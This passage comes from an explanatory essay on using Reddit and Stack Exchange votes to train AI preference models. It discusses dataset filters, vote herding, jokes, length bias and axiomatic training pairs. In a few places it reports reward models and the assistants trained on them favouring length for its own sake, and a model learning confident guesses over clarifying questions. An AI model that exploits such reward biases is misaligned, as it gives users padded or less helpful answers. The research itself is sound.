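| RMB | 73.8 | 76.7 | 76.1 | 74.2 |
| PPE-Human | 63.1 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| PPE-Objective | 59.4 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 60.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the gap doesn't affect performance. The average over the five benchmarks fits this conclusion, staying between 70.3 and 71.3. But between the smallest and largest gaps, the RewardBench score rises from 79.9 to 85.2 and the RM-Bench score falls from 75.2 to 71.1. Each cell has only one result, so some of this may be chance. However, RewardBench scores varied by only 2.4 points when the researchers split Stack Exchange by topic instead, so a rise of 5.3 is unlikely to be all noise.

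It isn't clear why scores on the two benchmarks move in opposite directions, since both cover chat, reasoning or mathematics, code and safety. Large gaps may come mostly from popular questions, and less popular, more specialised questions may be better preparation for RM-Bench. Testing this would require comparing the questions in each group.

The Stanford and WorldPM results are compatible because the teams tested different things. The Stanford team measured how well a model predicts further votes in the same subreddit, while Wang and colleagues used judgements from outside the forum. Cleaner labels could easily improve predictions of a subreddit's votes but make little difference to agreement with outside judgements. The teams also filtered pairs differently, one by the gap between the two scores and the other by their ratio, and a pair with a large gap can have a ratio close to 1.

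Neither quantity shows how likely it is that a lead arose by luck. If readers liked two answers equally and saw them equally often, each upvote would be like a coin toss. The last column below gives the chance that coin tosses would split the votes at least as unevenly as in each example, in either direction. The examples ignore downvotes and Reddit's extra point.

| Upvotes | Gap | Ratio | Chance if readers liked both equally |
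|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 2 | 2 | 2 | 69% |
| 20 and 10 | 10 | 2 | 10% |
| 100 and 50 | 50 | 2 | Under 0.1% |
| 12 and 1 | 11 | 12 | 0.3% |
| 500 and 489 | 11 | 1.02 | 75% |

A ratio of 2 is very weak evidence with 6 votes but very strong evidence with 150. A gap of 11 is convincing when one answer has a single upvote, but means almost nothing when both have about 500. A researcher could filter by the chance given in the table and keep, for example, only pairs below 5%. Real votes influence each other, so the true chances are higher than those in the table. A strict cutoff would also remove much of the Stack Exchange data, where most replies have fewer than 10 upvotes.

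### What happens to answers as a community grows

On Stack Exchange, growth usually means fewer answers per question. Dev, Geigle and colleagues (2017) analysed the network's archive up to September 2017 in *The Size Conundrum*. On Super User, a site about computer problems, a 1% increase in users went with a 0.95% decrease in answers per question. At that rate, doubling the users would almost halve the answers per question. The share of questions with any answer also fell, as did the share with an accepted answer.

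On most sites, answers per question fell as the number of users grew, especially on sites with more than 500 active participants a month. The site for theoretical computer science was an exception, with 0.8% more answers per question for every 1% more users. Dev and colleagues explain the usual decline by suggesting that an additional user tends to add more questions than answers.

This reduces the number of pairs faster than the number of answers. For example, 4,000 answers can form up to 6,000 pairs if they are split evenly among 1,000 questions, but only up to 2,000 if they are split evenly among 2,000 questions.

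Dev and colleagues also observe that requests for recommendations attract many answers, while questions about facts attract few. Researchers who choose communities for the number of pairs they supply will therefore tend to collect more questions of taste. SHP's objectivity criterion is meant to limit such questions.

There is less evidence about whether answers get worse. Lin and colleagues studied 45 million comments in the ten subreddits that Reddit made defaults, one of which, r/explainlikeimfive, is in SHP. The average comment score was 0.35 points lower in the six months around the change than in the year before it, but in the following year it was 0.30 points higher than in the year before the change. Complaints about bad posts became slightly rarer, and the subreddits' language did not become more like that of the rest of Reddit. Scores were 0.61 points higher in months when moderators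 removed an unusually large share of comments.

These results are reassuring about growth but weak evidence about helpfulness. As Lin and colleagues acknowledge, scores may have recovered because the content improved or because newcomers outnumbered the old members and liked different things. In the second case, scores would recover even though the community's idea of a good answer had changed. Reddit had also picked these ten subreddits for promotion, so they may have coped better than most.

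Lin and colleagues did find one lasting change: commenters gathered around a smaller proportion of posts as a subreddit grew. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) reports that the number of comments per user varies more widely in larger subreddits, while users of smaller ones are more likely to make very few comments. A large subreddit's pairs may therefore come from fewer discussions, and depend more on its most active writers, than its size suggests.

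A bigger audience can still help an individual question. In *Which Size Matters?* (2017), Tausczik, Wang and Choi followed 3,918 questions about big data on three Stack Exchange sites. For each question, they distinguished the people who might see it because they follow its topic, those who open it, and those who contribute to the solution. They found that all three numbers affect the quality of the solution. They argue that more readers bring more contributors and a better chance that an expert is among them. They judged quality a month later from the votes on the answers and the asker's choice of a best answer. Votes are an awkward measure here because an answer that more people read will collect more votes even if it is no better.

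None of these studies had experts grade answers from small and large communities without seeing the scores. Until someone does that, there is no good basis for setting a maximum size, and the main reason to set a minimum is that answers need enough votes.

### Who votes

The size of a community also doesn't show whose preferences its votes represent. The Stanford team say that demographic information is not available for individual subreddits. They describe Reddit's users overall as disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, and cite a Pew Research survey. That survey found that 6% of online American adults used Reddit in July 2013, almost ten years before SHP came out. Because it covered only Americans, it can't show how many users live elsewhere.

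Reddit has grown much larger since then. It reported 127 million daily visitors and more than 493 million weekly visitors as of 31 March 2026. These figures include people who only read, and voters may differ from readers in age, sex or country.

The effect probably depends on the subject. Where someone lives matters little to whether an answer in r/askphysics is correct, but it could matter a great deal in r/legaladvice, because the right answer to a question about a deposit or a dismissal depends on local law. If most voters there know American law best, they may prefer an answer that is wrong for an asker in another country. Collecting more votes from the same community would make that preference look more certain without making it more accurate.

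## Why should posts ask a question?

Votes can show which comment was more helpful only if somebody wanted help. That is presumably why the Stanford team chose subreddits where people expect a post to ask a question or give an instruction. A preference model will later be applied to users' requests and an assistant's replies, so its training data needs posts that resemble requests and comments that resemble replies. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) treats Reddit posts as a model's inputs and comments as its outputs.

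Suppose someone posts a link to a news story about a town closing its swimming pool. One comment is a joke about the mayor, another is an angry complaint, and a third gives figures from the town's accounts. Nobody asked for anything, so there is no task by which to compare the comments. The joke may get the most votes because it is funny, the complaint because readers agree with it, or the figures because they are new to readers. Training would still treat the comment with the most votes as the more helpful answer. If the post is a photograph, a text-only preference model also has no access to what the voters were reacting to.

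A question doesn't stop people from upvoting jokes, but it gives them something to judge a comment against.

### The filters behind the criterion

Several of SHP's filters make a thread look more like a request with replies. Stanford's documentation lists the rules but doesn't explain most of them, so the second column below gives each rule's likely purpose and the third gives a probable drawback.

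| Rule for Reddit | What it keeps out | What it also removes |
|---|---|---|
| Text posts only | News links and photographs | Questions about a picture |
| Top-level comments only | Replies to other comments | Follow-up questions and answers |
| No edited posts | Questions that changed after people had answered | Posts to which the asker added missing details |
| No comments by the asker | Thanks and updates | Solutions the asker found alone |
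| No comments by moderators | Reminders of the rules | Answers by moderators who know the subject |

SHP-2 is more lenient about edits on Stack Exchange, where it accepts an edited question as long as the edit came before the answers.

Even a text post can depend on something the model doesn't see. The question about raspberries in r/askculinary includes a link to a photograph, with the words "Like this, but down to the individual seeds". People who answered could open the photograph, but the model gets only its web address. Kumar and colleagues discard any pair whose post or comments contain an image, a video or a web address, so they would have lost this good question.

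Links in answers cause a similar problem. When a commenter linked some words to a web page, the Stanford team kept the words and removed the address. Voters may have rewarded the linked page, which could be a large part of a factual answer's value. Gardelli and Weber (2012), in *Why do you ask this?*, studied questions on Yahoo Answers, a general question-and-answer site. Of the answered questions that sought information, 21.7% had a web address in the first answer listed.

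Part of the request can also be cut during training. The Stanford team advise keeping each input under 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) by shortening the post, never the comments. Since the title comes first, cutting from the end will usually preserve the basic question, but it may remove the detail that made one answer better than another, such as the asker's deadline or equipment.

None of these filters requires a question, so researchers who use a mixed community like r/hiking can add a program that labels each post as a question or not, as Kumar and colleagues did. However, such a program may reject instructions, which SHP's criterion allows. It also relies on a post's form, and many posts are phrased as questions without seeking information.

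### Questions that seek information and questions that start conversations

*Facts or friends?* (Harper, Moy and Konstan, 2009) divides questions on such sites into informational and conversational ones. People ask informational questions to get facts or advice that they hope to learn or use, and conversational questions to start a discussion, often to gather opinions or express themselves. Gardelli and Weber give "How can I change the font size in a table in Latex?" as an example of an informational question and "What do you think of the dominance of Microsoft products?" as a conversational one.

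A conversational question can look like a request for a fact. In *Implicit Dimension Identification in User-Generated Text with LSTM Networks*, Makarenkov, Guy and colleagues (2019) discuss the question "Who is ultimately responsible for the oil spill in the gulf coast?" They consider it probably conversational because it has no ultimate answer and would likely start a debate.

Harper and colleagues' labelled data included only 151 questions from Yahoo Answers. Makarenkov and colleagues labelled a much larger random sample from the site, covering 2006 to 2016, and kept the 4,016 questions on which two people agreed. Of these, 55.6% were informational, compared with 61.2% in Harper and colleagues' data. Even on a question-and-answer site, then, about four in ten questions were attempts to start a conversation.

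Academics also use question sections to start discussions. *Information exchange on an academic social networking site* (2015) sorted 38 threads about library and information science from the question section of ResearchGate, a network for researchers. Seventeen sought information, seventeen sought discussion and four were not questions. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a specialist audience does not guarantee questions that seek information.

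Conversational questions are a problem for preference pairs. According to Gardelli and Weber, a single good answer can satisfy an informational question, but several answers together satisfy a conversational one better. Someone who asks what people think of Microsoft, for example, wants to hear many opinions. A preference pair marks one of two opinions as better, although neither alone could have given the asker what they wanted. The votes may then mostly show which opinion more readers share.

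Some of these questions may still be worth keeping. People also chat with assistants and ask for their opinions, and a preference model trained without such prompts would have little basis for judging the replies. But a forum's votes on members' opinions are a poor guide to how an assistant should answer, since the assistant is not a member of the group.

Many subjective questions are informational rather than conversational. In an earlier study of Yahoo Answers that Makarenkov and colleagues cite, annotators labelled only 34% of questions as objective. Much of the gap between this figure and the informational shares comes from requests for advice, which the earlier study's definitions count as subjective and Harper and colleagues' count as informational. For example, a woman who had entered the United States on a visitor's visa asked how to apply for admission to study. She needed advice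 about her own situation and information that would help her act. A researcher who drops every subjective question would lose many requests like hers, which are close to what people ask an assistant.

### Can a program tell them apart?

Harper and colleagues trained a classifier on each question's topic and the 500 most common words and two-word phrases in the titles. Gardelli and Weber later used the same features. Two judges labelled 500 questions from Yahoo Answers. They agreed that 265 were informational and 202 conversational, disagreed on 32, and set one aside. The resulting classifier was right 76% of the time, compared with 57% for calling every question informational. Harper and colleagues had reported higher accuracy, and Gardelli and Weber suspect that theirs was lower because they had to guess each question's topic with another program.

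Despite its 76% accuracy, the classifier would leave many conversational questions in a filtered dataset. It found 89.9% of the informational questions, but only 73.1% of the questions it labeled informational were actually informational. At these rates, it would keep about 326 of the 467 questions on which the judges agreed, and about 88 of those it kept would be conversational. Filtering would lower the conversational share from 43% to 27%. On Wiki Answers, a second site in the study, the classifier was hardly better than labeling every question informational (79.8% accuracy against 79.0%).

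*Identifying Informational vs. Conversational Questions on Community Question Answering Archives* (2018) repeated the original experiments on more data and reported better results from classifiers that also used other kinds of data and a large set of unlabelled questions. Its archive included each question's answers and votes, which researchers building preference pairs also have. A current language model would probably do much better than a program that counts common words, but researchers would still need hand-labelled questions to check it.

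Labelling by hand is more reliable once people have agreed on the rules. Two members of Makarenkov's team labelled three batches of 100 questions and discussed their disagreements after each. Their agreement rose from 75% on the first batch to 93% on the third. Students who received the resulting written guidelines agreed on 84.7%. People would need similar guidelines to consistently judge whether a post poses "a question or instruction", as the Stanford team puts it.

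Building pairs also raises the share of conversational questions, because they attract more answers. Gardelli and Weber's classifier labelled 26% of their 27,262 Yahoo questions as conversational. Those questions were more likely to get an answer (36.2% against 30.9%), and those that were answered were less likely to have only one answer (27% against 41%). By these figures, about 34% of the questions with at least two answers were conversational. Their share of the pairs would probably be higher, since some conversational questions had more than a dozen answers.

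The share of questions that are conversational varies widely by subject. The classifier labelled 94% of questions about family and relationships as conversational, but only 2% of those about science and mathematics. These figures are probably too extreme, since the classifier used the topic as a clue. Still, they suggest that the Stanford team avoided many conversational questions by choosing so many subreddits about science, engineering and the professions.

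### Three borderline subreddits in SHP

r/changemyview, r/asksciencefiction and r/explainlikeimfive supply 96,267 pairs, a quarter of SHP. All three meet the second criterion, but each sets a condition on the answer that an ordinary question does not.

The Stanford team replaced "CMV" with "Change my view that" in r/changemyview posts, which turns each post into an instruction. Most of these posts would still count as conversational under Harper and colleagues' definitions, since the poster wants an argument. But a user could reasonably give an assistant the same instruction, for instance to hear the best case against a plan before presenting it, so the pairs are useful for judging replies to that kind of request.

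Pairs from r/changemyview are much less useful when a user states a view and asks whether it is right. Sometimes the best answer is yes, and commenters there have little reason to give it. A preference model could learn from these pairs to favour disagreement. Rewriting the posts to ask explicitly for a counterargument should reduce this risk, because the model might not have learned what "CMV" means. The votes would still measure readers' opinions of the argument. Only the poster knows whether a comment changed their mind, and they would normally say so in a reply, which SHP leaves out because it collects only top-level comments.

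Questions in r/asksciencefiction look like ordinary requests for information, but people answer them from inside the fictional world. If someone asks why the pupils at a school for wizards write with quills, a good answer there might be that magic interferes with modern pens. Elsewhere, an answer about the atmosphere the author wanted would be just as reasonable, and many users of an assistant would prefer it. The question may not show which kind of answer the asker wants, so a model trained on these pairs could learn to prefer in-story explanations in general. SHP records the subreddit of each pair, so researchers could add its name before the question as context.

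r/explainlikeimfive is the closest of the three to an assistant's ordinary work. The difficulty is that voters judge simplicity as well as correctness. If the prompt contains the words "explain like I'm five", a preference for the simpler answer is what the asker requested. If it contains only "ELI5", or nothing, the model may learn that simpler answers are better for everyone, including a doctor who asks how a drug works. The Stanford team say they expanded abbreviations specific to a subreddit but give only "CMV" as an example. Anyone who uses the data should search these posts for "ELI5" and expand any that remain.

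r/changemyview is the weakest fit for a preference model meant to judge answers to plain questions. Dropping it would remove 11% of the pairs. The other two communities need only a clearer prompt.

### What a question with one reply leaves out

A conversation with an assistant often continues after the first reply. The person with the raspberries had to finish that weekend, and might have told an assistant that no shop nearby sold the enzyme. The assistant would then have had to suggest something else. On Reddit, that exchange takes place in the replies below a top-level comment, and SHP doesn't include those replies. Anthropic's HH-RLHF does contain conversations with several turns, which is a good reason to train on both datasets.

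SHP is also poorly suited to teaching a model when to ask a clarifying question, even though Askell and colleagues include asking for necessary details in their definition of helpfulness. Forum members do ask such questions. *How Well Do You Know Your Audience?* (2021) collected questions that commenters had asked posters on advice forums. Annotators agreed on whether the question was relevant to the post in 76% of a sample, and judged 94% of those questions relevant. Some of the questions were rhetorical, so the researchers trained a classifier to find the ones that sought more information.

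The preferred comment in each SHP pair is the later one, so a clarifying question posted before any other comment can appear only as the worse answer. Yet clarifying questions are most useful early, before others have written answers that don't fit. If the asker then adds the missing detail to the post, the filter against edited posts removes the whole thread. A model trained on SHP may therefore learn to prefer a confident guess to a sensible clarifying question.

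The last gap concerns tasks in which the user wants a piece of text, such as drafting a letter, shortening a report or correcting a translation. Someone in r/askhr is more likely to ask how to raise a complaint with an employer, and the replies will mostly advise on what the letter should cover. Votes on that advice are weak evidence of which of two finished letters is better. SHP-2 comes a little closer by including Stack Exchange's Code Review site, where programmers ask others to criticise their code, but the answers are still largely criticism. To judge drafts and edits, a preference model needs pairs in which people compared them.

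## How can one tell whether a community's votes reward helpfulness?

A community has a helpfulness norm if its members expect each other to value answers for how well they help the asker. The Stanford team's third criterion requires such a norm, but the team don't explain how they recognised one. Scores alone can't show that the norm exists, because people also upvote answers that they saw first, already had votes, made them laugh or looked thorough. A researcher can look for signs of the norm in how a community runs itself, and then estimate how far these other causes could account for its scores.

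### Signs of a helpfulness norm

Written rules are the easiest sign to find, but some apply to voting and others only to writing answers. Under Stack Overflow's guidelines, voters should reward useful, well-researched posts and downvote wrong information. r/askhistorians requires people who answer to cite sources, and r/explainlikeimfive encourages them to use simple language. Rules for answers change what readers can choose between, but readers may still vote for whatever they enjoy most.

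Site-wide rules don't help a researcher choose between communities. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) notes that helpfulness is part of the official answering guidelines of forums like Reddit and Stack Exchange. But in many subreddits, hardly anyone asks for help.

How a community enforces its rules is better evidence that its votes reward helpfulness than how the rules are worded. The Stanford documentation describes r/askhistorians as heavily moderated, and *LIMA* credits Stack Exchange's active members and moderators with maintaining its high-quality content.

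| Sign | Why it suggests a helpfulness norm | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Voting guidelines that mention usefulness | Voters can know what a vote is meant to express | Many voters may never read them |
| Moderators remove jokes | Readers choose between serious answers | Readers may still pick the more entertaining one |
| Answers must cite sources | Readers can check the claims | Readers may reward a citation they never open |
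| Flair for experts | Readers can see who has relevant training | Votes may follow the label and ignore the answer |
| Askers accept an answer | The person who needed help made the choice | One person may accept a wrong answer |

Flair is a short label beside a member's name. SHP includes the text of comments but not flair, so if readers upvote a comment because flair identifies its writer as a doctor, a preference model trained on SHP can only learn to predict those votes from the wording.

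An asker's acceptance of an answer is most informative where the asker can test it. A programmer can run the suggested code, but someone who asked about medieval taxes can only judge whether the answer sounds right. In *Wisdom in the Social Crowd*, Wang, Gill and colleagues found that accepted answers on Stack Overflow seldom had fewer votes than the average answer to the same question. However, voters can see which answer the asker accepted, which weakens this finding as evidence that votes reward helpfulness.

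Strict moderation makes the pairs from a community cleaner, but it also leaves fewer kinds of bad answer in them. If moderators delete jokes, no pair can include a joke as the worse answer, so the training data has no examples of a joke ranked below a better answer.

### Early answers have longer to collect votes

SHP deals with early posting by keeping a pair only if the later answer has the higher score. The documentation of SHP-2, which has the same rule, gives an example from Stack Exchange's site for academics. An anonymous peer reviewer asked what to say if an author later wanted to know whether they had reviewed the paper. The first answer, which had a score of 2, said it was fine to tell the truth and mentioned a paper that thanked its referee by name. The second, posted more than six hours later, had a score of 5. It told the story of the physicist Howard Percy Robertson, who refereed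 a paper by Einstein and Rosen and apparently never admitted it.

The second answer got more votes in less time, so its lead can't be due to a head start. If the first answer had scored higher, its six extra hours of exposure might have explained the difference, and the pair would not have qualified.

The rule removes only one explanation for the lead. Chance could also explain it, since seven votes would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 2 about 45% of the time if readers liked both answers equally. The story about Einstein may also have won votes because it is more fun to read.

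The comparisons the rule discards may matter more than those it keeps. Suppose five comments on a post have scores of 300, 80, 40, 60 and 20, in the order in which they appeared. Of the ten possible pairs, the rule keeps only the one in which the fourth comment (60) beats the third (40), so the comment with 300 votes isn't in the data. That is no loss if it got its votes by being first. But if an expert saw the question early and answered it well, the dataset omits the best answer in the thread and keeps a comparison between two less popular ones.

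A subtler problem is that the preferred answer in SHP is always the later one, so any text that reveals the order also reveals the label. A comment that begins "as others have said" can't have been the first. Later comments may also correct earlier ones or fill in what they missed. A preference model could lower its loss by learning to spot such comments, but that wouldn't help it judge an assistant's answers, which have no earlier answers to react to. Some of the SteamSHP models' accuracy may come from such clues.

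Researchers with access to whole threads could measure the problem by drawing pairs of comments at random, regardless of votes, and training a model to guess from the text which came second. Accuracy well above 50% would mean that the text contains clues to the order. For stylistic reasons, *LIMA* removed Stack Exchange answers that referred to other answers, and the same filter would remove the most obvious clues here.

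A less wasteful rule would also keep pairs in which the earlier answer won, as long as the two were posted close together. The two comments about raspberries were two seconds apart, and discarding such a pair would make no sense if their order were reversed. With both orders kept, the preferred answer would no longer always be the later one, and some of the quick, good answers would return to the data. However, researchers would have to decide how close is close enough, which probably depends on how fast a community votes.

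### Votes attract more votes

Even if two answers appear at the same moment, the one that happens to get the first upvote has an advantage. But a comment with a high score may go on to collect upvotes simply because it is good (Taylor, 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*), so researchers have to hand out the first vote themselves to measure that vote's effect.

Muchnik and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran such an experiment on a social news site similar to Reddit. They gave randomly chosen new comments an artificial upvote or downvote and compared them with comments they had left alone. Over five months, the experiment covered 101,281 comments, which users viewed more than 10 million times and rated 308,515 times (UPI, 2013).

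The artificial upvote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final scores by 25% on average. The downvote had no such lasting effect. According to Taylor, one of the researchers, some users followed the negative rating and others corrected it, and the two responses cancelled out overall. An undeserved early upvote therefore seems to be a bigger danger for preference pairs than an undeserved early downvote.

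Suppose two answers would each have ended with a score of 12, but one gets a lucky first vote. If that vote raises its final score by the average 25%, it ends with 15, and a dataset would record a preference where there was none. The score ratio would be only 1.25, so the minimum ratio of 2 that the Stanford team suggest considering would remove the pair. This is a decent argument for that filter, separate from whether it improves accuracy. The filter won't necessarily remove every such pair, because 25% is only an average and a comment on a busy thread may get several lucky votes in a row.

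The size of the effect on any particular subreddit is unknown. The comments in the experiment received about three ratings each, far fewer than popular comments in SHP. Muchnik and colleagues also found that positive herding depended on the topic and on whether the comment came from a friend or an enemy. Most people answering in r/askbaking presumably are neither friends nor enemies.

Herding may change people's opinions as well as who votes. Taylor reports that both manipulations drew attention and more votes, but also changed the share of upvotes within groups of users, so changed opinions were at least part of the effect. The Stanford team say it is uncertain whether such changes last, and warn that a model trained on SHP may be poor at predicting what people would choose if they voted without seeing the current score.

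The time-order rule gives some protection, since an earlier comment usually has the first chance to build a lead. A community that hid scores for the first few hours would be a better source in this respect, because its early votes would be more independent.

### Jokes

*LIMA* describes Reddit as geared more towards entertaining other users than helping them, and says that witty or sarcastic comments quite often get more votes than serious, informative ones. The researchers used 70 questions from r/AskReddit to test their assistant but took none of the answers, because the top ones were not reliable enough. The only Reddit answers they trained on were 150 hand-picked responses from r/WritingPrompts, where the task is to entertain readers.

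*LIMA* gives no count of joking answers, but *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) supports the claim with a systematic analysis. It uses sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal representation of a text into features, many of which people can interpret. Across seven datasets, a few interpretable features accounted for most of what an ordinary preference model could predict. Reddit users preferred informality and jokes, while annotators in HH-RLHF and in PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots, preferred answers without them.

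The contrast suggests that the setting matters. People browsing a forum may want to be amused, while an annotator comparing two replies for a researcher is thinking about the task. But votes on chatbot replies have faults too. The same analysis found that users of LMArena, the site that hosts Chatbot Arena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

A finding about Reddit users in general doesn't show how r/askphysics votes. The obvious way to avoid votes for jokes is to choose subreddits whose moderators remove them. In other subreddits, a researcher could use a language model to label joking answers, then drop the pairs in which a joke won. But if the pairs in which a joke lost stay in the data, a model trained on the data will learn that jokes always lose and will mark down a funny answer even when the user asked for one.

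### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, took 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange and picked the longer answer in each. This agreed with the votes 59.6% of the time. The same rule scored 55.7% on a dataset of annotators' choices and 63.1% on a dataset of pairs generated by a language model. Forum voters therefore don't seem unusually likely to favor longer answers.

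The trained preference model, however, tended to give longer answers higher rewards. When it scored eight answers to the same question, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.55, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Singhal and colleagues then used the model to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. Its answers grew from 203 tokens to 257, and a panel of simulated judges (OpenAI models prompted to act as annotators) preferred them to the original assistant's answers in 58% of comparisons. The researchers also trained an assistant without a preference model, rewarding it only for getting close to a length of 250 tokens. That assistant did just as well, with its answers preferred in 59% of comparisons.

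The forum votes probably taught the assistant something more useful than writing longer answers, although the judges' evidence suggests otherwise. The judges may themselves prefer longer answers. Also, 53% of the increase in reward remained when Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, so the model had picked up on other qualities.

Wang and colleagues found that reliance on length is strongest early in training. At that stage, their model's predictions matched Stack Exchange votes on 82% of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. A model that used only length would have scored 100% and 0%. As training went on, accuracy stayed roughly level on the first group and kept rising on the second. Larger models also relied less on length. The votes themselves favoured longer answers, but less strongly than the models' predictions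 did.

These results are encouraging for a team with millions of pairs and a large model, but a small model trained on 3,500 pairs from a single subreddit may never stop relying mainly on length.

Some preference for length is reasonable. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often favour detailed answers, which tend to be longer, and that users sometimes ask for detail explicitly. A short answer to a question about wiring a plug may leave out a step that keeps the asker safe. The aim should be to stop the reward model from rewarding length for its own sake, which is harder than removing all correlation between length and reward.

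Singhal and colleagues tried two relevant changes to the training pairs. First, they balanced the data by dropping pairs until longer and shorter answers had won equally often at each difference in length. Second, they added pairs in which the losing answer to a question beats a winning answer to another question. The table shows the results on Stack Exchange. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the simulated judges preferred the new assistant to the one trained on the original pairs.

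| Training pairs | Agreement with votes | Correlation of reward with length | Assistant's average answer | Preferred by judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 0.55 | 257 tokens | – |
| Balanced by length | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 tokens | 57% |
| Off-topic answers added | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 tokens | 58% |

Balancing improved the assistant even though it made the preference model worse at predicting votes. The judges can't have favored the new answers for their length, because those answers were more than 40% shorter. Lower agreement with votes therefore doesn't always mean a worse preference model, since some of what a model learns from votes is unhelpful. But neither change worked as well elsewhere. On the pairs generated by a language model, the judges liked the assistant less after either change, preferring it only 44% of the time.

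*LIMA* kept only Stack Exchange answers of between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, with a score of at least 10 and none of the unwanted phrases. The researchers trained one model on 2,000 filtered answers and another on 2,000 unfiltered ones. ChatGPT graded the first model's answers half a point higher for helpfulness on a six-point scale. But the filters removed all short answers, so this result too may partly reflect a preference for long answers in the grader.

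### Preferred answers can be wrong

Even an answer that wins without luck, jokes or padding can be wrong. The Stanford team say that the preferred comment in SHP is not necessarily the more factual one. Most comments cite no sources, so a reader who doesn't already know the answer has to judge a comment by how convincing it sounds. In r/askdocs, a confident mistake about a drug may well get more votes than a correct answer full of qualifications.

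SHP's minimum score for comments makes this worse in one respect. It often excludes false claims that readers recognise as false, so the wrong answers that remain are mostly ones that readers believed, and some of them will appear as the preferred answer.

SHP-2 partly avoids this problem on Stack Exchange by keeping negatively scored answers as likely examples of misinformation. Suppose one answer to a question about a database has a score of 6 and another, which would delete the user's data, has −3. A model trained on this pair learns to rank a plausible but harmful answer lower, which it would not learn from Reddit. Voters also downvote for other reasons, such as when an answer repeats an earlier one, so a negative score is only a rough sign of error.

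A researcher can improve the odds that votes reward helpfulness by favouring subjects where voters can test whether an answer works, such as programming and baking. Even in these subjects, many people vote as soon as they have read an answer, before they could have tested it.

The top answer may also not be very good, since votes can only rank the answers that people happened to write. Rosset and colleagues checked their training data by asking annotators to compare ChatGPT's answers with the highest-voted human answers, and 57% of the judgements favoured ChatGPT. The annotators were contractors, not experts in each subject, so they may have been judging polish as much as accuracy.

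### Adding what the votes leave out

Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, accepted that upvotes are a noisy sign of usefulness and asked what else a preference model would need to learn. They started with 905,000 Stack Exchange posts, each with at least one answer that had 30% more upvotes than another answer to the same post.

Their loss takes account of how decisive the vote was, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not:

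loss = max(0, m − (r(better) − r(worse))), where m = log₁₀(votes for better / votes for worse)

If one answer has 20 votes and the other has 10, the margin m is 0.30. If the model gives the better answer a reward only 0.10 higher, the loss is 0.20. Once the difference reaches 0.30, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. With 100 votes against 10, the difference in reward has to reach 1 before the loss is zero.

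A model trained on these votes alone gave low rewards to ChatGPT's answers, including ones that people rated highly. It also couldn't tell a good answer to the question from a good answer to a similar question. Rosset and colleagues suspect several causes: machine-written answers have a different style, the votes are noisy, and Stack Exchange, because it is well moderated, has hardly any irrelevant answers for a model to learn from.

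They therefore added pairs built to illustrate five further principles, which they call axioms.

| Principle | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (the original votes) | More upvotes | Fewer upvotes |
| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| Groundedness | ChatGPT's answer, written with web passages to hand | ChatGPT's answer without them |
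| Truthfulness | An accurate answer | The same answer with believable errors |
| Relevant evidence | An answer based on relevant passages | An answer based only on irrelevant ones |
| Thoroughness | The two top-voted answers, combined by a language model | An answer with fewer votes than either |

In the relevance pairs, the rejected answers come from related questions, and answers with more upvotes are more likely to be used. The rejected answers are therefore about as long and well written as the preferred ones, so the model has to check whether an answer fits the question. For the truthfulness pairs, a language model split an answer into separate claims, falsified each one and rewrote the result as fluent prose. Annotators also checked each type of pair, and the researchers dropped any type in which annotators chose the supposedly better answer less than 70% of the time.

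Rosset and colleagues ran two main tests. In the first, the model ranked the real answers to a question among about 40 answers to related questions. Its score was 100 times the average of 1 divided by the position of the top-voted answer, so a model that always ranks that answer first gets 100 and one that always ranks it second gets 50. In the second, the model chose between machine-written answers to difficult research questions and was scored on how often it agreed with the majority of at least three annotators, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

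| Training signals | Ranking, Stack Exchange | Ranking, r/explainlikeimfive | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes only | 31.2 | 11.1 | 38.3% |
| Upvotes and relevance | 64.3 | 54.5 | 34.2% |
| Upvotes, relevance and groundedness | 65.5 | 55.1 | 56.5% |
| All six | 64.6 | 53.6 | 66.8% |
| GPT-4, prompted to judge | 45.5 | 39.6 | 65.4% |

The model trained on upvotes alone agreed with annotators well below half the time, so it tended to prefer the answer they liked less. For example, annotators chose GPT-4's answers over ChatGPT's in 94% of cases, and this model agreed with them in only 28%. A model of about 220 million parameters trained on all six signals slightly outperformed GPT-4, although GPT-4 rated 8.9% of cases as ties.

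Relevance pairs account for nearly all of the improvement in ranking but none of the improvement in agreement with annotators. This suggests that the model's main problem was judging machine-written text rather than understanding what makes an answer good. The groundedness pairs are the first in the sequence in which both answers come from ChatGPT, and the first to take agreement above 50%. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with how language models write, regardless of the principle behind the pairs. Training on an equal number of ChatGPT's answers without the principles would have shown how much of the gain came from that familiarity.

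The results were weaker in another of their tests, which used pairs of answers from WebGPT, an assistant that searches the web. The model trained on upvotes alone picked the answer annotators preferred 51.1% of the time, and the model with all six signals did so 58.1% of the time. Always picking the longer answer matched the annotators' choice 56.7% of the time.

The relevance pairs are the easiest part of this to copy because they need no language model, only answers to other questions on the same forum. Singhal and colleagues' off-topic pairs are made in nearly the same way. Relevance pairs make up for the irrelevant answers that moderators have removed, so a strictly moderated community loses less of its value as a source. But a preference model's choice between two relevant answers by forum members still depends mainly on what that community's voters rewarded.

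## Should communities built on personal experience be left out?

A parent who asks other parents how they got through a baby's first months may get exactly the help they wanted. A forum built on such answers could easily be large, helpful and full of questions, and still fail the Stanford team's objectivity criterion. Whether a preference model learns anything about this kind of help therefore depends on that criterion.

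### What "some objectivity" requires

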